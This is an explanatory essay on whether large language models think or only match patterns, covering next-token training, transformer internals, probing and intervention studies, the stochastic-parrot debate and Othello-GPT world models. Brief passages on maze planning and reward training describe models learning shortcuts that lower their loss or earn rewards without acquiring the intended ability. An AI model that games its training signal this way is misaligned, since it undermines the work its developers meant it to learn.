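# Do Language Models Think or Only Match Patterns? Internal Representation, Belief, and the Comparison with Human Perception and Memory

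## What a language model computes, and what "thought" and "pattern matching" mean

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. It has learned to predict how text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which can hold conversations, write software and solve advanced mathematical problems. Researchers disagree about how to describe what happens inside them. Some say the models form thoughts, or states close enough to thoughts to deserve the name. Others say they only match patterns, and that readers imagine a mind behind the text because it is fluent.

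Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical debate, note that researchers in different disciplines use words such as "reasoning" and "understanding" differently and so risk talking past one another. The term "pattern matching" is just as ambiguous. There is little dispute, however, about what a model computes.

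### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Before a model can process a text, software cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, taken from a fixed vocabulary. English words mostly survive whole, because English makes up so much of the training text, while other languages break into smaller pieces: Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next:

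P(next token | previous tokens)

The upright bar means "given". Training improves these probabilities. Any stretch of existing text already contains the right answer, namely the token that did come next, so nobody has to label anything. The training program computes a penalty, the loss, from the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −ln P(correct next token | previous tokens)

If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. At 0.9 it would be 0.11, and at 0.01 it would be 4.6, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a hesitant one. The program averages the loss over many tokens, calculates how a small change in each parameter (adjustable number) would affect that average, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats this on more text. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405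 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The formula has no term for grammar, facts or meaning, so a model learns these only as far as they help it predict.

### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all large language models use a network design called the transformer. Jurafsky and Martin's running example, the fragment "So long and thanks for", is enough to show each step of its computation.

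The model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. At this point the list for "thanks" is the same in every sentence. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. One modest-sized model, described in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each token position.

Each layer applies attention and then a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. For every token, the model computes how relevant each earlier token is and takes in a sum of information from those tokens, weighted by relevance. Several "attention heads" do this in parallel, and some specialise. In "she got some expert opinions on the damage to her home", one kind of head links "her" to "she". In the fragment about thanks, attention can carry information from "So", "long" and "thanks" to the position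 of "for", which would otherwise hold little more than information about the preposition itself. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

Neither step overwrites what was there. Each adds its result to the running list of numbers at that position, which researchers call the residual stream:

final state = embedding + all attention updates + all feed-forward updates

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the residual stream is the only channel through which the components of a standard transformer pass information across layers and positions. This makes the network easier to study, since whatever a later layer uses has to be in the stream at some point. The list of numbers in the stream at one layer and position is called an activation, and most experiments on what models represent involve reading or changing activations.

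After its final layer, the model converts the state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Only the last position has access to the entire input, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a four-word vocabulary, the score for "all" is 1.2, and e to the power of 1.2 is 3.32. The four such values add up to 7.49, so the probability of "all" is 3.32 divided by 7.49, or 0.44.

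| Next token | Score | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

In the last step, sampling, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also describes. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so a low value favours the most likely token and a high value makes the probabilities more even. If the program draws "all", it appends the token and runs the network again on "So long and thanks for all", after which "the" has a probability of 0.77 in the textbook's example. The program produces long answers by repeating these steps, one token at a time.

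### Pretraining and post-training

A language model is first trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. This phase, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then train the model further, in what is called post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into steps. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests with good responses, using the same loss as in pretraining. In preference alignment, it is given two responses to one request, and training makes the one that people or another model preferred more likely. Finally, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model works on problems with checkable answers. One of the textbook's examples is to find the total number of slices in two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 each, and training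 strengthens whatever led to the right answer, 48.

A chatbot still produces tokens one at a time, but its probabilities no longer come only from learning to predict web text. Overlooking this is one of two mistakes behind what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, the inference from "its training task was to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens".

### Four things called "architecture"

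The word "thought" can refer to at least four things. People often say that something in the architecture of language models rules out thought, but an argument about one of these things may not apply to the others.

The training objective is the task that the loss measures, such as next-token prediction. The network design is how the network's parts are connected, as in a transformer. Either can change without the other. BERT, an older model, is also a transformer, but it learned by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. Networks with other designs, such as recurrent networks or state-space models, can also be trained to predict the next token. Even careful authors confuse the two. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, call next-token prediction an "architectural choice".

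The kind of input a model takes and its ability to act are also separate matters. A transformer can process text alone or images and sound as well. Jurafsky and Martin point out that "language model" has a technical sense, a system that predicts the next word, and an everyday sense, an agent that converses and acts in the world. Such an agent may be the same network with access to tools, a database and a record of earlier steps.

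This distinction matters for judging objections. The worry that a model knows words but not the things they name is about its input, while mathematical proofs that transformers cannot solve certain problems are about the wiring. Some of those limits weaken when the model can write out intermediate steps, even though its wiring stays the same.

### Thought, belief and representation

A definition of "thought" is useful only if evidence could show whether a system meets it. One testable definition is that a thought is an internal state that is about something and can combine with other such states to produce new ones. Thinking is the sequence of steps from some of these states to others. For example, remembering that a shop closes at five and seeing that it is ten past five can lead someone to a third thought, that the shop is closed.

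A belief, unlike a mere thought, represents something as true and guides what its owner says and does. A person can entertain the thought that the shop is open without believing it. Both thought and belief require representation, an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong.

These definitions are permissive. The philosopher Paul Boghossian, whose view Millière and Buckner discuss, holds that a person who makes an inference must take the premises to justify the conclusion. If inference requires attitudes of that kind and models have none, models cannot reason, however well they perform. Many philosophers think this requirement is too intellectual, because it would also exclude unconscious reasoning and most of what animals do. The permissive definitions let experiments test whether models think,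 but a "yes" then means less than some people will assume.

None of this concerns conscious experience. A system might have thoughts and beliefs in the sense defined here without feeling anything, and evidence that it has them is not evidence that it is conscious.

### Three readings of "pattern matching"

On the crudest reading, a model retrieves stored text. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that converses by looking up each remark in a giant table of all possible exchanges. Such a machine would have no thoughts in the sense above, because nothing in it leads from one contentful state to another. Success on material that the model cannot have stored would count against this reading.

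Models do store some text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured how readily models reproduce passages from books. Larger models generally reproduced more, and *The Great Gatsby* was reproduced more often than the other books. For one passage, the chance of an exact copy was zero but the chance of a copy within five edits was 0.86, so tests that look only for exact copies can miss much of the stored text. A model's continuation of "So long and thanks for" may also be stored text, since "So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish" is the title of a well-known novel.

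However, a model can store only a limited amount of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on training hundreds of transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. If the same rate held for Llama 3.1 405B, it could store roughly a tenth of a bit for each token of its training text. It could not hold most of that text word for word, because even a token that one could already guess with probability 0.6 takes about 0.74 bits to specify.

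Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) provide more direct evidence in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in English passages with invented strings, keeping the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as -ed. Then they asked models to translate the result into English. One passage was a sports item published that same day, so it could not have been in any model's training data. From "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs", Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered "he had 88 receptions for 884 yards", and it also identified a one-year contract for $12 million. However, it named the wrong teams and turned years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth". We would expect such errors from a system that reconstructs a typical football story from clues, but not from one that looks up the original. The paper's two examples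 of new text are illustrations rather than a systematic test, but Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, report that translations of such texts are often close to the original.

On a less crude reading, models do produce new sentences, but only from surface statistics: which tokens tend to occur near which, and in what order. Zimmerman and colleagues tested this view as the strong form of the charge that models are "stochastic parrots". A correct answer that surface statistics make unlikely would be evidence against it, so they described fictional languages with odd rules to five model set-ups, gave no examples of the output, and checked whether the answers moved in the direction the instructions called for. For every rule at least one model clearly complied, though familiar wording still had a strong influence. In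 a simpler test, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples in which happy texts were labelled "negative" and unhappy ones "positive", then checked whether the next answer followed the examples or the usual association. Models often switched between the two during pretraining. On film reviews, small models stuck to the association, while large ones often followed the examples.

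There is also evidence for the sceptical view. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) collects findings that suggest models rely on surface features. Models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and small format changes that preserve meaning can lower accuracy drastically. Surface statistics seem to explain some behaviour of some models, but not all of it.

The remaining reading of "pattern matching" is harder to refute and much less damning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) describes a system that responds to the whole content of a case, by its similarity to what the system already knows, instead of extracting an abstract form and applying a rule to it. For example, if Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. The problem has the same form if a painting replaces Chicago, but a painting suggests a room, where people seldom think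 in compass directions, so a system that responds to whole cases may do worse on it. Equal performance across such pairs would count against this reading, especially if experiments also showed that the parts of the network that track the form produce the answer.

A system of this kind can have thoughts. Its states may be about rooms, cities and directions, and one may lead to another, though not by a rule that ignores content. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas go further and call pattern matching a key ingredient of intelligence, including human intelligence. But the term risks becoming so broad that it excludes nothing. Zimmerman and colleagues concede that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, essentially everything in their own paper is pattern matching. The more careful sceptics in Millière and Buckner's survey face much the same problem. They say that models interpolate, meaning that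 they succeed on cases sufficiently similar to their training examples and fail elsewhere. The strength of that claim depends on whether "similar" refers to the wording or to the situation described.

### Probes and interventions

Behaviour alone often cannot settle which reading is right, which is why researchers are interested in looking inside the models. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that uneven performance might come from a system that has an abstract ability but expresses it only sometimes, and that mechanisms sensitive to content might produce behaviour that looks abstract.

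Millière and Buckner use grammatical number as their example. A model continuing "The keys to the cabinet" should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. To test whether the network represents the subject's number, a researcher can train a probe on sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural. The probe is a simple classifier that learns to distinguish the two from the activations at one layer. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the subject's number.

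A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. The noise of a car's engine carries information about the car's speed, but muffling the noise would not slow the car. To show that the network does use the information, researchers have to change its activations and see how its output changes. Ablation removes a component or a piece of information. Experiments have found, for example, that erasing information about grammatical number impairs a model's subject–verb agreement. Steering adds something to an activation, such as the average difference between activations for plural and singular subjects. Swapping, often called activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher can run the model on "The key to the cabinets" and on "The keys to the cabinet", copy an activation from the second run into the first, and check whether the model's prediction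 changes from "is" to "are".

Interventions can mislead too. Damaging a network impairs many of its abilities, and a large enough change to its activations may put it into a state that no real text would produce. An experiment is convincing when researchers predict a particular change, such as a switch from a singular to a plural verb, and observe it while the rest of the output stays sensible.

### The main positions

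Millière and Buckner describe a range of views on whether models have beliefs and similar attitudes. At one end, sceptics regard attributing such attitudes to models as a category mistake that comes from treating machines as people. Fictionalists accept it as a useful pretence. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein think the evidence from inside the networks supports real representations, but they doubt that these amount to full beliefs, partly because a model's answers shift with the wording of the question. David Chalmers proposes looking for generalized attitudes, which resemble belief and desire without sharing every feature of the human kind. At the other end, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that models answer questions has reason to accept that they have both.

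Views on reasoning divide similarly. Some require a subject who appreciates reasons, while others require only the right kind of transition between internal states. Millière and Buckner think the case that language models reason is tenuous on the first view and increasingly suggestive on the second, at least for what transformers can do in principle.

These camps also differ over what would count as evidence. For Cappelen and Dever, coherent conversation is enough to justify the attribution, without examining the network's internals. Goldstein and Levinstein require evidence from probes and interventions. Neither kind of evidence will persuade a sceptic who thinks that text-only training can never connect a word to its object, so a reply to that sceptic has to address training.

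## What training on next-token prediction does and does not settle

A common argument against thought in language models starts from how developers train them: the model only predicts the next token, so it does not think. To reach that conclusion, the argument needs three premises:

- Developers train language models only to predict the next token.
- A system's training task fully describes what happens inside it.
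- Predicting the next token involves no thoughts.

People often trace this argument to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), but the paper's argument is somewhat different. Bender and her colleagues hold that a language pairs forms with meanings and that training text contains only the forms, a view she and Alexander Koller had earlier defended with a thought experiment about an octopus. Human speakers intend to communicate, and they model each other's minds as they talk. The training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", so, they argue, a language model's text cannot rest on an intention to communicate or on a representation of the world or the reader. In their view, the text seems coherent because readers tend to find meaning in anything fluent. They call the model a "stochastic", or random, parrot because it joins word sequences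 according to how likely they are to combine.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) distinguishes the charge that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" from the charge that it is a "next-token predictor". A parrot mimics sounds without predicting anything, but a system that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to their meaning. Both charges still rest on an inference from how the network was trained to what happens inside it.

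### From the training task to the inside of the network

In philosophy, a "debunking" argument uses the history of a behaviour to undermine what the behaviour seems to show. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, sort the debunking arguments about language models into two kinds. According to superfluity arguments, training already explains what a model does, so the explanation doesn't need to include thoughts. According to exclusion arguments, the model's history rules out its having thoughts.

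The argument that thoughts are superfluous works only if an explanation without thoughts competes with one that includes them and is better. Often the two are compatible. An account of someone's neurons does not usually refute the claim that she reached for a glass because she was thirsty. Similarly, "it predicts the next token" does not refute "it reasons", because some prediction problems are reasoning problems. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to get the logic right, and to continue "2 + 2 =" it has to get the sum right. Next-token prediction includes a huge number of such tasks. A model may fail to learn reasoning from them, but the training objective does not imply that it must.

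Grzankowski and colleagues also find the training explanation uninformative, because whatever a model writes, a critic can say that it predicted the next token. That description applies equally to a model that solves puzzles about other people's beliefs using superficial cues and to one with a general grasp of what people believe. They do think debunking has some force against a model's reports of conscious experience, since training text is full of people describing their feelings, which may be enough to explain why a model produces similar descriptions.

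*Stochastic Parrots* argues that training on next-token prediction rules out understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might come to represent writers' intentions because doing so helps it predict what they write. Their reply shows that the paper's claim is unproven, but not that any model has learned to represent intentions.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar case in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) by comparing training to evolution. Evolution optimised humans for survival and reproduction, but a person solving a maths problem is thinking about maths, not reproduction. Alexander argues that prediction shaped language models in the same way, and that their internal steps need not look like guesses about tokens. He cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude decides where to break a line of text, a procedure nobody could have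 inferred from the training objective. Claude represents the number of characters as a position along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and it compares such numbers by rotating the helix.

The comparison with evolution has weak points. Alexander himself calls it "slightly off", because evolution corresponds more closely to the companies that design models, and next-token prediction to the way a brain learns by predicting sensory input. That second parallel depends on a theory of the brain that is still debated. Evolution also shapes genes and leaves much of the brain's wiring to experience, while training adjusts every parameter of a model to lower the loss, so we might expect a model to stay closer to its objective than a person does to survival and reproduction. And the comparison can show only that training on a simple objective could produce thought, since evolution also produced organisms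 that do not think, such as moss.

### Why prediction can require tracking hidden causes

A better reason to expect something like thought inside a predictor is what accurate prediction requires. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a blog post, gives the example of a medical case history. A doctor who writes that a patient came in with a cough and then developed a fever only has to record what happened, but a system that has to predict the word "fever" before reading it has a harder task. It can make some progress by learning that coughs and fevers often appear together, but to keep improving it needs something like a theory of the disease.

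Two coins are enough to show the mathematics. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. Someone picks one of them at random, keeps it hidden, and reports the flips. Before the first flip the chance of heads is 50%. After two heads, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the coin is A:

P(A | two heads) = (0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.32 / 0.34 ≈ 0.94

The chance of a third head follows from it:

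P(third head) = 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 ≈ 0.76

| Flips so far | Chance that the coin is A | Chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| heads, heads | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.80 | 0.68 |

A predictor that ignored the hidden coin and always gave heads a 50% chance would have an average loss of 0.69. One that gives heads a 76% chance after two heads has an average loss of 0.55 at that point, so training favours it, although nobody tells it that there are two coins.

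However, a predictor can arrive at these numbers in more than one way. It could store the right answer for every possible sequence of flips, though twenty flips would already require about a million entries. It could keep a running count of heads minus tails, since each head multiplies the odds of coin A by four and each tail divides them by four. Or it could calculate the probability of A directly. All three methods give the same predictions, so the predictions alone do not reveal which one the predictor uses. In this example, the chance of heads is also always 0.2 + 0.6 × P(A), so a researcher who found P(A) in a network's activations could not tell whether the network tracked the coin or had only prepared its next answer.

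Shai, Marzen and colleagues dealt with both problems in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) by looking inside small transformers. They generated the training data with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer who sees only the tokens can keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every token, as in the coin example. The researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state. A system can have a belief state in this technical sense without having beliefs in the ordinary sense.

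In one experiment the generator had three hidden states and emitted the tokens A, B and C. The ideal observer's probabilities for the three states add up to one, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points the observer can reach form a fractal, a shape that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its residual stream to the observer's probabilities. The map reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which input belonged to which point, the mapped points clustered in the middle of the triangle instead.

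In another generator, different belief states can give the same next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. After the first bit, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, whichever bit it was, but predicting the third bit requires remembering the first. The transformer still represented the two cases differently. Distances between its activations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). So a model can learn to keep information that is useless for the next token because later tokens depend on it. In this case the information was spread over several layers, and the researchers found it only when they combined them all.

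These generators were far simpler than English, with three to five hidden states and a vocabulary of two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues also did not intervene on the activations, so they did not test whether the network used the information. A network can also predict well without arranging the information in this way. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without a linear map of the belief states. Similarly, *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that one can stretch the activations at a layer and undo the change in the next step, which alters the geometry but leaves every output the same.

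Later work has moved closer to real language. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), five independent hidden processes jointly determined each token, and nothing in the data indicated that there were five. The trained network used about 10 dimensions, which is the number needed to track each process separately, rather than the 242 needed to track every combination of their states. When the researchers made the processes interact, so that tracking them separately reduced accuracy somewhat, networks still began by tracking them separately and added dimensions only gradually. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) finds that ordinary pretrained models represent variables that change independently in the text, though in overlapping parts of the activation space.

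In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a variable in readable prose by steering a language model, as it wrote, along one of eight directions in its activations. The active direction moved at random between neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the finished text alone. A probe of its activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the writing process. But a probe of a second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached 52% on the same documents. Most of the success therefore came from recognising clues in the recent text, and only a small part from having learned how the hidden variable moves.

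### What the objective leaves behind

Prediction can produce rich internal structure and still shape how a model fails. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, set out to find such effects, and their work is a partial answer to the complaint that "it predicts the next token" explains everything and predicts nothing. They reasoned that a model trained on text will lean towards probable text whenever it is unsure. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

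P(input | output) × P(output)

In a task with a single right answer, the first factor should determine the output. But the model estimates that factor imperfectly, so the second factor, how common the output is as a piece of text, can change which output it produces.

The clearest test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. When GPT-4 decoded messages with a shift of 13, it got 51% right if the answer was a probable English sentence and 13% if it was an improbable string of words. It scored 82% with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A shift of one is the usual textbook illustration, and Julius Caesar used a shift of three, so both appear often on the web. When "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we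 are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Difficulty does not explain this pattern, since anyone who can shift letters by one and by three can shift them by two. Tokenization does not explain it either, because GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of the words in a separate test. When sorting words, GPT-4 put them into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. Web text mentions reverse alphabetical order about 150 times less often. For numbers, where both orders are common, GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%.

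McCoy and colleagues claim that the rare tasks are harder for models, not impossible, and they note that better prompts can raise accuracy a good deal. Even so, the cipher results are strong evidence that GPT-4, under plain prompting, was not applying one general rule for shifting letters, and they are consistent with a system that relies on similarity to familiar cases. They are weaker evidence that the model does not think, because human beings also have weaknesses that come from their origins. McCoy and colleagues give the example of lower back pain, which biologists attribute partly to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. An origin need not determine everything a system does, as Alexander argues by comparison with evolution, but it can explain some of the system's odd weaknesses.

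Training for reasoning reduced these effects without removing them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview of OpenAI's o1, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. It did much better on rare versions of tasks, such as forming acronyms from the second letters of words, where its accuracy was 99.9% compared with GPT-4's 3%. Yet its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on ordinary ones, although it was almost perfect at both. The preview dates from September 2024, and the exact figures will not hold for current models. The token counts suggest a more lasting conclusion, that a model can be equally accurate on the common and rare versions of a task and still need more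 computation for the rare one.

### A task that next-token training fails to teach

Critics also say that a system which produces one token at a time cannot plan. They usually argue that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, think the deeper problem is that training on the next token may prevent a model from learning the plan at all. A model that makes occasional mistakes may still have learned a good plan, and a program that checks its work could help it recover.

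Their test is a simple maze in which several paths lead out from a starting point and never meet again. The model receives the start, the goal and a list of all the connections in random order, and has to write out the path from start to goal. Only the first step is difficult, because several connections leave the start and the model has to look ahead to find which one leads to the goal. After that, each point has only one connection onwards.

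During training, however, the model sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. To predict the fourth point on the path, it can look at the third and find the connection leading from it, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's unintended cues. Once a model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more about planning from the later points. It has to learn the difficult first step from the token for that step alone, and it fails. At test time it can follow a path but has to guess which one to take, so with five paths it would reach the goal about one time in five. Both Transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed in this way, which suggests that the cause is the training method rather than the architecture.

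At least two changes to training can help. One is to hide the earlier part of the answer, so that the model has to predict the whole path from the maze alone, which worked in some settings. The other is to have the model write the path backwards from the goal, where every step has only one possible continuation. This second change still uses next-token prediction, so the model fails because of the combination of that objective with a particular order of writing. The result therefore doesn't show that next-token predictors cannot plan, but it does show that a model can reach low loss on most tokens without learning the one ability a task was meant to teach.

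### When the training is no longer only prediction

Developers trained GPT-3 almost entirely to predict text, but they also put today's chatbots through post-training. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how models such as o1 learn partly by maximising rewards. A reward for a correct proof or a working program does not depend on whether the text resembles anything a person wrote.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that post-training can change what a language model is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy when its manufacturer added colours and moulds and developed it for that use. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and on their view it is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reworked the basic product for that purpose. Post-trained language models are more like Play-Doh, since developers adjust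 the parameters themselves to make the models better at answering questions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) adds that one should describe the whole system in use, including its tools. On a genetics test, a model that could query biological databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Training on rewards does not settle whether a model thinks, either. Like the prediction loss, a reward for correct answers does not specify the mechanism that produces them, and a model might earn it through shortcuts. Li and colleagues used small networks to test what post-training does to the structure learned from prediction. They first trained the networks to track two hidden variables, then trained them on a task in which only one variable mattered for success. Information about the other variable mostly survived, but the networks did not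 always keep using it. After training on example answers, a probe could recover the part relevant to the next token about as well as before (98% of the original level), but the variable's influence on the network's choices fell to 15%. Training on rewards preserved this influence if it included a penalty for drifting from the original model's probabilities. Without the penalty, the networks settled on one of the equally correct answers and ignored the second variable. The researchers found similar effects in open language models, and they report that most current recipes for reward training omit the penalty. A probe may therefore find information in a post-trained model that the model learned for prediction but no longer uses.

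## How models encode the situations that text describes

Suppose a story mentions a chest with a key in it, and then someone takes the key out. Readers can infer that the chest is now empty. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used probes to recover facts of this kind from inside language models. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) took the result as evidence that models encode such facts "at least weakly", and looked for a clearer case in a board game.

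How clear that case is depends on what counts as a representation.

### Tests for a representation

Machine learning researchers often call any activation a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science use the word only for a state that carries information about something, that the system uses, and that can be wrong. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns these three requirements into criteria that researchers can test.

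The first criterion has a standard measure, called mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before the activations h are known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a noun is as likely to be singular as plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that is 90% sure each time, and right 90% of the time, leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The activations therefore carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the noun's number, and a better probe might find more.

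Ablation tests whether a model uses the information it encodes about a property. It should remove only that information, which is difficult because the same activations usually carry information about several properties at once.

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One might explain the error by saying the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state inside the model represents the word's part of speech and can represent it incorrectly.

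Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, adds that a representation should support robust behaviour, which persists through small changes in circumstances. A map of Toronto represents the streets for someone who navigates by it, but not for someone who only uses it to soak up spilled milk. Yetman also expects a representation to help with a range of tasks, as a map helps its owner travel between any two points in the city. Harding's criteria, by contrast, apply to one task at a time.

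The two also disagree about error. *Representation in large language models* drops the third criterion because accuracy and success don't always go together. A driver who holds an accurate map backwards will reliably get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways can do well with a map that is wrong about everything else. But both maps are still right or wrong about Toronto. The examples show that an error need not cause a failure, but they don't show that a state could represent something without being able to be wrong.

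### A board game learned from lists of moves

Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs across the board.

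The training data listed the squares that players chose, in order, but never showed the board. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can choose, and nothing indicated that C4 lies next to B4 or that discs have colours. One version of the network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

After the network was trained on random games, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data. A network trained on the remaining games still made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time when they tested it on all four openings, which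 it could not have done by looking up stored games.

Predicting legal moves does not show that the network represents the board internally. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow that calls out legal moves until someone is curious enough to inspect its perch. Li and colleagues inspected the network by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which only weigh and add up activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes that were small neural networks got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network.

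The researchers then adjusted the network's activations, starting at a middle layer, until the probe classified a square as holding a black disc when it held a white one. They let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contains such a board, so memorized games cannot explain this result.

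*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why linear probes had done so badly. It found that the network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so no single weighted sum of the activations tracks its colour. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

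Editing also became simpler. The researchers turned a disc from "yours" into "mine" by adding the probe's direction for "mine" to the residual stream, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and cut errors from 2.73 to 0.02. These edits produced the right set of legal moves, so later layers must use these directions as the state of a square.

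The states for individual squares therefore meet all three of Harding's criteria. They carry information about the board, the network uses that information to choose moves, and an edit can make them misrepresent the real game, with predictable effects. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

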